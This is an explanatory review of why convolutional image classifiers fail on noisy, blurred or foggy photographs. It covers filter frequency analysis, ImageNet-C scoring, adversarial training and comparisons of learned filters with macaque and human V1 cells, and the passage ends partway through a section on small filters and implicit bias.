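# Robustness of convolutional networks to image distortions and the role of their learned filters

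## What are filters, spatial frequencies and distortions?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model used mostly on images. It takes the pixel values of a picture, passes them through a stack of layers, and outputs a score for each category in its training set, such as "toucan" or "pelican". Most of the layers consist of filters, which are small arrays of numbers that slide across the image and respond to particular local patterns. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them over many passes through a collection of labelled photographs until the scores match the labels.

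The convolutional networks of the 2010s classified ordinary photographs well but lost much of their accuracy on photographs with noise, blur or fog, which people cope with easily. Some recent models outperform people on certain distortions, as Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) note in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. One suspected cause of the networks' errors is their learned filters. Many of these filters respond to very fine detail, while comparatively few cells in the primary visual cortex of primates prefer such detail. If noise and blur mainly damage fine detail, a network that depends on it should be fragile, and different filters might make it more robust. Testing that idea requires terms from signal processing and neuroscience, and an agreed way to count errors.

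### What a filter computes

Take a 3×3 filter and lay it over a 3×3 patch of a grey image. The layer multiplies each of the nine pixels by the weight that lies on top of it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter one pixel along and repeats the sum. For an image $I$ and a filter $K$, the result at row $r$ and column $c$ is

$$F(r,c)=\sum_{m}\sum_{n} I(r+m,\,c+n)\,K(m,n).$$

The grid of results $F$ is called a feature map. A colour image has three values per pixel, so the filter has 3×3×3 = 27 weights and the sum also runs over the three colours. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps, and each filter in the next layer spans all 64. Between layers, the network applies a nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero.

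Two filters show how much the weights matter:

$$A=\frac19\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1&-1\\-1&8&-1\\-1&-1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

On a flat patch where every pixel equals 0.5, $A$ gives 0.5 and $B$ gives zero. On a fine checkerboard of ones (white) and zeros (black), $A$ gives 5/9 over a white pixel and 4/9 over a black pixel, so the checkerboard turns into nearly uniform grey. $B$ gives 4 over white and −4 over black, which exaggerates the pattern. $B$ is a high-frequency filter, meaning one that responds most to rapid changes between nearby pixels.

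### Images as sums of waves

Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness varies across an image. Computer scientists usually count it in cycles per image, where one cycle is one bright bar plus one dark bar, and vision scientists in cycles per degree of visual angle. Converting between them requires knowing the angle the image covers for the viewer or camera. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) reviews work by the physicists Ruderman and Bialek, who photographed a New Jersey park in images 256 pixels wide that covered 15 degrees. The finest stripes such an image can hold alternate at every pixel, which makes 128 cycles per image, or about 8.5 cycles per degree. An octave is a doubling of frequency.

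The Fourier transform of an image, as Fleet and Jepson (2005) explain in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, is a decomposition into a weighted sum of sinusoids. Each sinusoid is a pattern of smooth stripes with its own frequency and direction. For an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels, the weight of the pattern with $u$ vertical and $v$ horizontal cycles is

$$\hat I(u,v)=\sum_{m,n} I(m,n)\,e^{-2\pi \mathrm{i}\,(um/H+vn/W)},$$

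where $\mathrm{i}$ is the imaginary unit. The magnitude of this complex number is the strength of the stripes (their amplitude), and its angle is their phase, which fixes where the bright bars fall. The squared magnitude is the power. No information disappears in the process, since an inverse transform restores the image exactly.

Filters become much easier to analyse in this form, because of the convolution theorem:

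$$\widehat{K*I}=\hat K\cdot\hat I.$$

Sliding a filter across an image multiplies each frequency in the image by a number, the filter's gain at that frequency. Strictly, this holds only if we ignore effects at the image border and use a flipped copy of the filter, but the flip doesn't change the size of the gain. A convolution can therefore strengthen a frequency, weaken it or shift its phase, but it cannot create a frequency that the image lacks. For vertical stripes of $f$ cycles per pixel, the gain of the averaging filter $A$ is $(1+2\cos 2\pi f)/3$. This is 1 for a flat image ($f=0$), 0.87 at $f=0.1$, $1/3$ at $f=0.25$ and 0 at $f=1/3$. The gain of $B$ is nine times the difference between 1 and the gain of $A$, which is 0 for a flat image, about 1.1 at $f=0.1$ and 6 at $f=0.25$.

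*Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues, 2022) uses the theorem to rewrite a whole network as a chain of multiplications, one for each frequency. This is exact only for an idealised network without the nonlinear steps. In a real network those steps mix frequencies, so researchers can't read the network's frequency reliance (how much its decisions depend on each frequency band) directly from its weights, as they can the gain of a first-layer filter. They have to measure it by altering the images and counting the errors.

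### What a photograph contains at each frequency

Photographs of the natural world have a surprisingly regular spectrum. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, of cortical cells, digitised six scenes from England and Greece, chosen to contain no buildings or roads, and found that amplitude fell roughly as one over frequency. Power, being the square, falls as

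$$P(f)\propto \frac{1}{f^{2}}.$$

So at ten times the frequency, a typical sinusoid carries a hundredth of the power, whereas white noise has a flat spectrum. Field used only six photographs and named exceptions, including a field of grass and the night sky, but the rule has held up well since. *Image generation with shortest path diffusion* (Das, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2023) fitted exponents of 2.1 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel images, and 2.05 for a 64×64-pixel version of ImageNet, the large photograph collection used in most of the experiments on robustness. *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) reports that the exponent differs slightly between land and underwater scenes and between natural and man-made ones. Godfrey and colleagues give the exponent for power as about 1, which matches Field's figure for amplitude instead.

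High frequencies still contribute substantially to an image's energy because there are many more of them. The number of distinct sinusoids in an octave grows as $f^2$, which cancels the fall in power, consistent with Field's finding of roughly equal energy in every octave. In an image 224 pixels wide, the octave from 56 to 112 cycles should hold about as much energy as the one from 7 to 14. The higher octave spreads that energy over 64 times as many sinusoids, so each is faint and a little noise can mask it.

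Low-pass filtering keeps the slow variations in an image and removes the fast ones. Blurring does this, as does shrinking an image and enlarging it again, and the optics of the human eye have the same effect. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels multiplies the amplitude at a frequency of $f$ cycles per pixel by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2}$. With $\sigma=2.5$, a setting used by Wolff and colleagues, a 224-pixel image keeps about 78% of its amplitude at 10 cycles per image, 14% at 28 cycles and almost nothing at 56. In a photo of a cat, the texture of the fur vanishes while the outline and broad patches of colour remain. High-pass filtering instead removes the shading and large areas of colour, leaving thin edges and fine texture on a nearly uniform background.

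Networks can classify photographs correctly far more often than chance using only the low or only the high spatial frequencies. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested networks on severely filtered images from ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, so guessing would score 0.1%. With low-pass filtering, accuracy stayed above 30% even when the images looked like simple globs of colour. With high-pass filtering, it exceeded 50% on images so faint that the researchers had to rescale the pixel values before people could see anything in them. Fine detail that people barely notice evidently carries a good deal of information about what is in a photograph.

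### The visual cortex and the Gabor filter

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Each V1 cell has a receptive field, the small region of the visual scene in which a stimulus changes the cell's activity. In 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel divided V1 cells into two main classes. A simple cell responds to a bar or edge at a particular orientation and position. A complex cell also prefers an orientation, but *From receptive profiles to a metric model of V1* (2018) explains that its response does not depend on the pattern's phase. No single linear filter can reproduce a complex cell's responses.

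For simple cells a linear filter works fairly well as a first approximation, and the standard choice is the Gabor filter: a sinusoidal grating that fades out under a bell-shaped Gaussian envelope. In the notation of the neuroscientist Dario Ringach, which *LGN-CNN* (2019) sets out, it reads

$$h(x',y')=A\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{x'^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{y'^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f x'+\phi),$$

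$$x'=(x-x_0)\cos\theta+(y-y_0)\sin\theta,\qquad y'=-(x-x_0)\sin\theta+(y-y_0)\cos\theta.$$

*The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics* (Loxley, 2013) explains how each parameter corresponds to a property of the cell. The point $(x_0,y_0)$ is the centre of the receptive field, and $A$ is a scale factor. The angle $\theta$ is the direction in which the grating varies, so the preferred bars lie at right angles to it. The cell's preferred spatial frequency is $f$. The phase $\phi$ determines the filter's symmetry. At zero, the filter has a bright central bar with dark flanks, and at 90 degrees it has a bright side and a dark side, like an edge. The envelope's widths across and along the bars are $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$, respectively. A filter whose envelope is longer along the bars than across them distinguishes orientations more sharply than frequencies.

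Ringach multiplied each width by the frequency to get two unitless numbers, $n_x=\sigma_x f$ and $n_y=\sigma_y f$, which describe the filter's shape regardless of its scale. The envelope covers only one or two bars when $n_x$ is small and many when it is large. When $f$ is zero, the cosine is constant and the filter is a smooth blob.

A Gabor filter with several stripes is band-pass, meaning that its gain peaks near $f$ and falls on both sides, faster if the envelope is wide. Since a filter in a network's first layer is also a set of weights over an image patch, researchers can fit the same formula to it and compare its preferred frequency with that of a simple cell in V1. The comparison is limited because V1 also contains complex cells, and real simple cells are only roughly linear.

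### Common corruptions and adversarial perturbations

A distortion is any change to an image that leaves the identity of the object intact. The standard test of distortions is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the ImageNet validation photographs and applied 15 types of computer-generated corruption, each at five levels of severity:

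- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

The types disturb different frequencies, so a change that helps a network with one may hurt it with another.

Some corruptions are simply harder than others, and a plain average of error rates would let the hard ones dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is a network's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

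$$CE_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the mean over the 15 types, in per cent. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. In the 2019 results, ResNet-50, a much deeper network, had an mCE of 76.7. Its error rate on clean images was 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. SqueezeNet made slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images (41.8%) but had a worse mCE, 104.4.

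A lower mCE may only reflect better accuracy overall, rather than better resistance to distortion. The benchmark therefore has a second score, the relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no change in this score from AlexNet to the ResNets. Comparisons between papers also need to use the same measure. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), for example, reports both the mCE and the plain average error, which are not interchangeable.

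An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an image's pixels that an attacker computes to make a particular network misclassify the image. Fog and sensor noise, by contrast, do not depend on the network. Corruption robustness is therefore average performance over distortions that might plausibly occur, whereas adversarial robustness is performance under the worst $\delta$ of size at most $b$.

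Adversarial training is the usual defence. At each step the training program looks for a perturbation that raises the network's loss (its penalty for wrong answers), adds it to the image, and then adjusts the weights $w$ to lower the loss on the altered image. Written as one problem,

$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le b} L\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $f_w$ is the network, $x$ an image, $y$ its label and $L$ the loss. Yin and colleagues treat the method as a form of data augmentation, the general name for training on altered copies of images. Seen that way it belongs with simpler recipes such as adding random noise, and it can change how a network handles ordinary corruptions too.

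### Two meanings of overfitting

People who say that high-frequency filters make networks "overfit" may mean either of two things. In the textbook sense, a network overfits when it memorises its training examples, which shows up as higher accuracy on those examples than on new images from the same source. More training images from that source would normally shrink the gap.

The other sense concerns shortcuts, which are features that predict the label throughout the training distribution but fail outside it. Yin and colleagues describe an experiment on a doctored set of handwritten digits, in which the position of a single pixel revealed the label. A network that relies on this pixel does well on new digits that have it and badly on digits that don't. The network need not have memorised any images, and training it on more doctored digits would not help. The problem appears as a gap between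 in-distribution accuracy, measured on images from the same source and conditions as the training set, and out-of-distribution accuracy, measured on images from different ones.

This second gap is weaker evidence of a shortcut when the new images are distorted, because distortion can hide the object. In thick fog, for example, any classifier, human or artificial, will make more mistakes. A drop in accuracy suggests a shortcut only if another classifier, such as a person or a differently trained network, can still recognise the same images.

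It also matters what the network met in training, which leaves four cases to keep apart:

| Test images | Kind present in training | Kind absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | New photographs from the same source | Undistorted photographs from another source |
| Distorted | Noisy photographs, after training with that noise | Foggy photographs, after training without fog |

Whether a distortion such as fog counts as absent from training depends on the training set. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on the ImageNet-C corruptions and ask researchers who do so to state it clearly. They permit training with other distortions, including uniform noise. Uniform noise looks a lot like the benchmark's Gaussian noise, so whether a distortion is absent from training is sometimes a matter of degree.

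## How do learned filters differ from those in primate visual cortex?

The suspicion that networks have too many high-frequency filters comes from comparing them with V1. Neuroscientists have measured which patterns individual V1 cells respond to most strongly by placing electrodes in the brains of macaque monkeys, whose contrast sensitivity is close to that of humans. Networks are easier to measure, since researchers can read the weights or show the network any image, but it is hard to make these measurements comparable with those from V1.

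### Preferences and shapes in macaque V1

De Valois, Albrecht and Thorell (1982), in *Spatial Frequency Selectivity of Cells in Macaque Visual Cortex*, recorded from 358 V1 cells. Of these, 228 had receptive fields within 1.5 degrees of the centre of gaze (the fovea), and 130 had receptive fields 3 to 5 degrees away. For each cell, they found the best orientation and then drifted gratings across the receptive field at several spatial frequencies and contrasts. A cell was more sensitive to a frequency if it needed less contrast to reach a fixed level of response, and its preferred frequency was the one to which it was most sensitive.

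The preferred spatial frequencies of foveal cells ranged from 0.5 to 15 cycles per degree, or nearly five octaves. Across the whole sample, the mean preferred frequency was 3.0 cycles per degree for simple cells and 4.4 for complex cells. Complex cells made up about 80% of the cells that preferred more than 8 cycles per degree, so comparing learned filters with simple cells alone would leave out most of V1's high-frequency cells.

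Most cells were band-pass. Their median bandwidth, measured at half of peak sensitivity, was 1.4 octaves for simple cells and 1.5 for complex cells, with individual cells ranging from 0.6 to more than 2.5. This selectivity arises late in the visual pathway. Cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the relay between the retina and V1, respond to nearly every frequency up to a sharp cut-off and lose only a little sensitivity at low frequencies.

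Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, mapped simple cells in two dimensions by flashing a rapid sequence of gratings and correlating each grating's appearance with the cell's spikes. Adding up the gratings, weighted by these correlations, gives a picture of the cell's receptive field. Ringach discarded recordings in which the eye might have moved, and Gabor functions fitted the receptive fields of the remaining 70 cells well.

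In a plot of the shape numbers $n_x$ and $n_y$, the cells fell roughly along a single curve, from round blobs near the origin to receptive fields with several long stripes. The blob-like cells are low-pass and respond to almost any orientation, so some V1 simple cells do not resemble the textbook grating.

Ringach also fitted Gabor functions to filters from sparse coding and independent component analysis, two algorithms that learn an efficient description of natural images without labels. Most of these filters had more stripes than the monkey cells, and hardly any were blobs. So even filters that weren't trained for classification can look like Gabors individually but have a different mix of shapes from the monkey cells. Ringach cautioned that the result depends on how researchers prepare the images and which version of the algorithm they use.

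### First-layer filters

AlexNet, the 2012 network that serves as the reference for the corruption error, has 96 filters of 11×11 pixels in its first layer. In the picture of them published by its developers, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, many are oriented gratings of various frequencies that look a lot like Gabor filters, although the training procedure didn't specify such shapes. The filters also include coloured blobs, gratings that continue at nearly full strength to the edge of the patch, and a few checked patterns. The checks and the abruptly ending gratings have no obvious counterpart among Ringach's cells. On a 224-pixel image, an 11-pixel filter is also too small to hold a full cycle of any grating below about 20 cycles per image.

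Convolutional networks don't always learn Gabor-like filters. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, trained a small network with 3×3 filters on 8,000 images from CIFAR-10. Its first layer contained patches of opposing colours instead of oriented stripes. Leutenegger scored each filter by dividing the highest peak in its Fourier spectrum by the spectrum's mean, which gives a high value to a filter with one dominant frequency. Trained filters averaged 1.99 and untrained, random ones 1.73, with standard deviations of about 0.5. Whether a network learns Gabor-like filters in its first layer evidently depends on the filter size and the training images.

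### Gabor patches shown to ResNets

First-layer weights don't reveal what units in later layers respond to. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, therefore ran the network through a simulated electrode experiment:

1. They chose a layer to stand for V1. Using regression, they predicted recordings of 166 macaque V1 neurons from each layer's responses and took the layer that predicted them best.
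2. They showed the network 1,000 Gabor patches, covering every combination of ten frequencies, ten orientations and ten phases. The frequencies rose in half-octave steps from 2.5 to 56 cycles per image.
3. For each filter in the chosen layer, they recorded the unit at the centre of the feature map and averaged its responses over all orientations and phases. The ten averages form a tuning curve, and its peak is the preferred frequency.
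4. They drew 150 units at random and compared their preferred frequencies with those of V1 cells. They repeated the draw 1,000 times.

To put networks and monkeys on one scale, Kong and colleagues assumed that an image spans 6.4 degrees of visual angle. The highest frequency, 56 cycles per image, then equals 8.75 cycles per degree. For V1, they read the numbers off the histogram of foveal cells that De Valois and colleagues had published:

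| Gabor patch (cycles per image) | Same, at 6.4° per image (cycles per degree) | V1 band (cycles per degree) | V1 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.39 | 0.35–0.5 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.5–0.7 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.7–1.0 | 3 |
| 7.1 | 1.1 | 1.0–1.4 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.4–2.0 | 17 |
| 14.1 | 2.2 | 2.0–2.8 | 22 |
| 20 | 3.1 | 2.8–4.0 | 18 |
| 28.3 | 4.4 | 4.0–5.6 | 19 |
| 40 | 6.3 | 5.6–8.0 | 9 |
| 56 | 8.75 | 8.0–11.2 | 4 |

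Three quarters of the V1 cells preferred frequencies between 1.4 and 5.6 cycles per degree, and only 4% preferred the top band. In the ResNets, by contrast, many units preferred the top frequency. Adversarially trained networks showed this less than standard ones and had more units at around 3 cycles per degree.

The similarity score compares cumulative distributions:

$$S = 1-\max_i |X_i-Y_i|,$$

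where $X_i$ is the fraction of network units that prefer band $i$ or a lower one, and $Y_i$ is the same fraction for V1 cells. Identical distributions score 1. A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.763 ± 0.033 and an adversarially trained one 0.817 ± 0.032. For the smaller ResNet-18, the scores were 0.771 ± 0.039 and 0.790 ± 0.036.

These scores limit how many units could have preferred the top frequency, because any excess over the V1 share counts in full towards the gap. On average, at most about 28% of units in the standard ResNet-50 and 22% in the adversarially trained one preferred that frequency. These upper limits are several times the V1 share, but most units in both networks preferred lower frequencies.

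Adversarial training raises the score by about one and a half standard deviations for ResNet-50 but only half of one for ResNet-18. Those standard deviations come from redrawing 150 units from the same network, so they don't measure how much the score would vary if the network were retrained. Better evidence comes from a wider comparison of 40 networks, 14 of which had some form of robustness training. Accuracy on adversarial images correlated with the frequency score at $R=0.544$, and the frequency score correlated at 0.663 with how well a network predicted the V1 recordings.

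Both distributions also have problems at the high end. The V1 counts sum to 101, which suggests that they are percentages or cover only part of the foveal sample of 228. They stop at 11.2 cycles per degree, although De Valois and colleagues found foveal cells with peaks as high as 15, so the reference may slightly understate V1's preference for fine detail. The network's 224-pixel input image can hold up to 112 cycles, twice the highest frequency tested. A unit that prefers 80 cycles would probably have been assigned to the top band, so the test can't show how far above V1 the network's preferences extend.

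### How much of the response encodes fine detail

Kong and colleagues also looked for a preference for detail without using gratings. They showed a network a few thousand photographs, recorded every unit in a layer, and applied principal component analysis. This finds the pattern of activity across units that varies most from image to image, then the next most variable pattern, and so on. The list of variances is the eigenspectrum, and it often follows a power law,

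$$\lambda_n\propto n^{-\alpha},$$

where $\lambda_n$ is the variance of the $n$th component. With $\alpha=1$, the 100th component has a tenth of the variance of the 10th. With $\alpha=0.5$ it has about a third, so much more of the layer's activity goes into the later components.

Carsen Stringer and colleagues found an exponent of about 1 in mouse V1, using roughly 10,000 neurons, and linked the later components to finer features of the image. Their theory also connects the exponent to robustness, because a tiny change in the image can cause an unboundedly large change in the responses if the exponent is below 1.

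Kong and colleagues found an exponent of at least 1 in macaque V1 and much less than 1 in the networks, although they warn that 166 neurons may be too few for a stable estimate in V1. Adversarial training raised the exponent slightly across the layers of both ResNets but did not bring it close to V1's. The gap remained when the researchers sampled 166 network units to match the monkey data, so the networks' larger number of units does not fully explain it.

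Slow decay fits the idea that networks encode more fine detail than V1 does, but the decay exponent poorly predicts which networks resist attacks. Across the 40 networks, it correlated with adversarial accuracy at only 0.362. When Kong and colleagues used a different regression method to choose the V1-like layer, the correlation fell to 0.159 and was not statistically significant. The frequency score still correlated with adversarial accuracy at 0.624 after the same change.

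### Reading frequencies from the weights

A third approach is to analyse the filters themselves, in every layer. Lukasik, Gavrikov and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Native CNN Robustness with Filter Frequency Regularization*, did this with the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. They wanted a measure that they could then penalise during training. The transform rewrites a $k\times k$ filter as a weighted sum of $k^2$ fixed patterns. Up to a scale factor, the pattern with vertical frequency $i$ and horizontal frequency $j$ is

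$$V_{ij}(m,n)=\cos\!\Big[\frac{\pi i}{k}\big(m+\tfrac12\big)\Big]\cos\!\Big[\frac{\pi j}{k}\big(n+\tfrac12\big)\Big],$$

with $i$, $j$, $m$ and $n$ running from 0 to $k-1$. For a 3×3 filter, each cosine is one of three short sequences: flat (1, 1, 1), a gradient (0.87, 0, −0.87), or a peak-and-trough pattern (0.5, −1, 0.5). Pairing them in two directions gives nine patterns.

The averaging filter $A$ from the previous section consists entirely of the flat pattern $V_{00}$. The high-frequency filter $B$ from that section has half of its energy (the sum of its squared weights) in $V_{22}$, the finest pattern, and a quarter each in $V_{02}$ and $V_{20}$, so it contains no flat part and no gradient. The cosine transform gives real numbers, unlike a Fourier transform, and averaging their magnitudes over all the filters in a layer produces a small heat map of the frequencies the layer uses.

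Lukasik and colleagues drew these maps for two networks trained on ImageNet without any robustness measures, EfficientNet-B0 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. The early layers used all frequencies about equally or used high ones more. Deeper layers clearly used low frequencies more, and some seemed to discard most of the high ones.

The researchers then trained EfficientNet-B0 on CIFAR-10, once normally and once adversarially, and tracked the first three convolutional layers through 120 passes over the training images. Adversarial training shifted these layers towards low frequencies early on, while deeper layers showed no obvious difference. This shift is in the same direction as Kong's result, although the images were only 32 pixels wide. However, in the first layer, networks trained against one common type of perturbation mostly learn filters that act as thresholds and are hardly smooth.

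In deep layers, a filter's frequency describes how its weights vary across a feature map that earlier layers have shrunk and transformed, not across the image itself. A low-frequency filter there pools a feature over neighbouring positions, and that feature may be a fine texture. The bias of deep layers towards low frequencies therefore does not show that the network ignores fine detail in the image.

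Frija-Altarac and Toews (2025), in *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification*, used the cosine transform to split the 3×3 filters of VGG16 and ResNet-50 into nine patterns. Three of these, the flat pattern and the two gradients, held 79% of the filters' energy in VGG16 and 62% in ResNet-50, compared with about a third for random weights. Deleting the other six patterns sharply reduced accuracy, but eight more passes of training with the remaining three restored it to more than 92% of its original level.

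Two things reconcile this with the idea that networks have many high-frequency filters. First, the energy figures average over all layers, most of which are deep, and they exclude ResNet-50's first layer because its filters are 7×7. Second, a gradient is low-frequency only compared with other patterns that fit into three pixels. For vertical stripes of $f$ cycles per pixel, the gain of the horizontal gradient is proportional to $|\sin 2\pi f|$, which peaks at $f=0.25$, or 56 cycles across a 224-pixel image. This is the highest frequency in Kong's experiment. A first layer of 3×3 gradients would therefore appear low-frequency under the cosine transform but high-frequency in a test with gratings.

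### How much depends on the assumptions

The weakest part of Kong's comparison is the assumption that the image spans 6.4 degrees of visual angle. The figure comes from earlier work on the same monkey recordings, but a network has no eye and a photograph has no fixed viewing distance. If the image spanned 12.8 degrees, 56 cycles per image would be 4.4 cycles per degree, the average preference of complex cells. At 3.2 degrees, it would be 17.5 cycles per degree, higher than the preference of any cell in the sample of De Valois and colleagues. Doubling the assumed width lowers every unit's preferred frequency by an octave, which could largely eliminate the network's surplus of high-frequency units.

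Adversarial training lowers the filters' preferred spatial frequencies in cycles per image, whatever the field of view. This brings them closer to those in V1 at a field of view of 6.4 degrees, but the standard network might match V1 better if the field of view is wide enough.

The heat maps show that filters change with depth, so the choice of layer matters. Picking the layer that best predicts V1 neurons is reasonable, and generally selects one in the first half of the network. But this method is based on how well overall responses match, and a neighbouring layer that predicts the neurons almost as well could have a different frequency distribution.

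A V1 cell's measured preference also reflects earlier visual processing. The optics of the eye blur the image, and LGN cells cut off high frequencies sharply. To the extent that these stages are linear, their gains multiply, so the wiring within V1 might favour higher frequencies than the cell as a whole does. A first-layer filter works directly on pixels. Kong's procedure accounts for this difference better than reading the weights does, because the gratings pass through all the earlier stages in both the monkey and the network. It doesn't show whether the difference in preference comes from the filters or from the sharper images that networks receive.

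Kong and colleagues' use of foveal cells also suggests that the real difference is larger than the score implies. An image 6.4 degrees wide extends 3.2 degrees to either side of the point of gaze, and De Valois and colleagues found no cells tuned to the very highest frequencies 3 to 5 degrees from that point. A network, however, applies the same filters across the whole image.

The comparison also depends on how one counts. A network filter counts once even though it covers the whole image, while each V1 cell covers only its own receptive field. Cells tuned to high frequencies tend to have small receptive fields, so it takes more of them to cover the same area. If V1 represented all frequencies with equal precision, the number of cells should keep rising with frequency, but De Valois and colleagues point out that it rises only up to about 3 cycles per degree. Counting kinds of receptive field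 instead of cells would make V1's share of high-frequency filters even smaller.

### Untrained networks and human V1

If training gives networks filters that V1 lacks, an untrained network might resemble V1 more closely than a trained one. Leutenegger reported this result in April 2026, using functional MRI scans of three people who had looked at 720 photographs. These scans measure brain activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Leutenegger used representational similarity analysis, calculating how much the V1 responses to each pair of photographs differed, doing the same for the first-layer responses of the small CIFAR-10 network, and correlating the two sets of differences. The untrained network scored 0.053 and the trained one 0.022. Both scores are tiny, but comparing each person with the average of the other two gives only 0.051, so the untrained network did about as well as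 the data allow.

This result came from testing a network on images 224 pixels wide after it had learned from images 32 pixels wide. In August of the same year, Leutenegger (2026), in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, found that the difference between the networks disappeared when the test images were also 32 pixels wide. The untrained network still led by 0.035 when the photographs were shrunk to 32 pixels and enlarged again, which removes fine detail, so fine detail did not explain the gap at 224 pixels. The average brightness of each photograph alone scored 0.054, as well as any of the networks.

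*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, November 2026) traced the untrained network's advantage to how the analysis had scaled the data. Each voxel has its own typical level of activity. Unless this common pattern is removed, the similarity between two responses depends largely on how strongly each photograph drives V1 overall. Removing it cut the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. Leutenegger also used regression to predict each voxel from the network's features, keeping their positions in the image. With this method the trained network predicted V1 better, and it did so again in all eight people in a second dataset. The April paper now opens with a note that its central result is not robust.

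The regression scores were low for every network. With features averaged over a 4×4 grid, the trained network's predictions correlated with the voxel responses at 0.086, compared with 0.106 for a simple measure of local brightness and contrast. Even a bank of Gabor filters scored no higher than 0.021 at any grid size. A low score on these scans is therefore weak evidence that a network's filters differ from those in V1.

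## Why does training produce high-frequency filters?

The surplus of high-frequency units in standard ResNets, compared with V1, is not inevitable, since adversarial training reduces it without any change to the architecture. Researchers have traced it to the architecture, the training images, the training objective and the learning process, and some constraints on the visual cortex have no counterpart in ordinary training. Several of these causes could operate at once, but they predict different things:

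| Proposed cause | Prediction | What researchers have varied to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Small filters with shared weights | Larger filters, or separate weights at each position, lower the frequencies | Filter size and weight sharing, mostly in small networks |
| Frequencies in the training images | Sensitivity follows whatever the images contain | The frequencies in the images |
| Training objective | Some objectives amplify faint detail | The alterations that the network must ignore |
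| Order of learning | Fine detail comes late in training | Mostly nothing; they observe networks as training proceeds |
| Noisy learning rules | Filters acquire random speckle | The learning rule, in AlexNet |
| Missing biological constraints | Blur, noise or costs remove high-frequency filters | Noise only, in a one-layer network |

Most of these tests measure how sensitive a whole network is to each frequency, or which frequencies its adversarial perturbations contain. The comparison with V1 used a different measure, the preferred frequency of individual filters.

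### Small filters and shared weights

The architectural explanation starts from linear networks, which leave out the nonlinear steps between layers. However many layers such a network has, it computes one weighted sum of the pixels, with overall weights $\beta$. Many choices of $\beta$ may classify the training images perfectly, but gradient descent, which lowers the loss in many small steps, ends up at a particular one. This tendency is called an implicit bias because the loss does not specify that choice.

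Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, worked out which $\beta$ that is. In a fully connected network, where every unit has its own weight for every unit in the previous layer, training approaches the $\beta$ with the smallest sum of squares (the smallest L2 norm) that still separates the classes by a fixed margin. The number of layers makes no difference. In a convolutional network with filters as large as the image, training instead approaches a stationary point of

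$$\Big(\sum_k|\hat\beta_k|^{2/L}\Big)^{L/2},$$

subject to the same margin, where $\hat\beta_k$ is the weight at frequency $k$ and $L$ is the number of layers.

A $\beta$ with a weight of 1 at one frequency has the same sum of squares as a $\beta$ with weights of 0.71 at two, so the bias of a fully connected network does not distinguish them. The convolutional penalty for the first is 1 at either depth considered here, while for the second it is 1.4 when $L=2$ and 2.8 when $L=4$. Training therefore favours solutions that use few frequencies, and does so more strongly in deeper networks. But the formula treats high and low frequencies alike. Gunasekar and colleagues also cautioned that smaller filters, which practical networks use, could change the bias.

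In *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024) proposed that small filters, applied with the same weights at every position, bias training towards high frequencies. Under this implicit Fourier regularisation hypothesis, the bias should appear in both $\beta$ and adversarial perturbations, provided that fine detail is useful for the task.

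The argument rests on the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, by which a pattern confined to a few pixels can't also be confined to a narrow band of frequencies. In a filter one pixel high, a single weight responds equally to all frequencies, so 75% of its energy lies above 1/8 cycle per pixel, or 28 cycles across a 224-pixel image. Three equal weights reduce that share to 34%, and no other choice of three weights makes it noticeably lower. Eleven equal weights reduce it to 8%.

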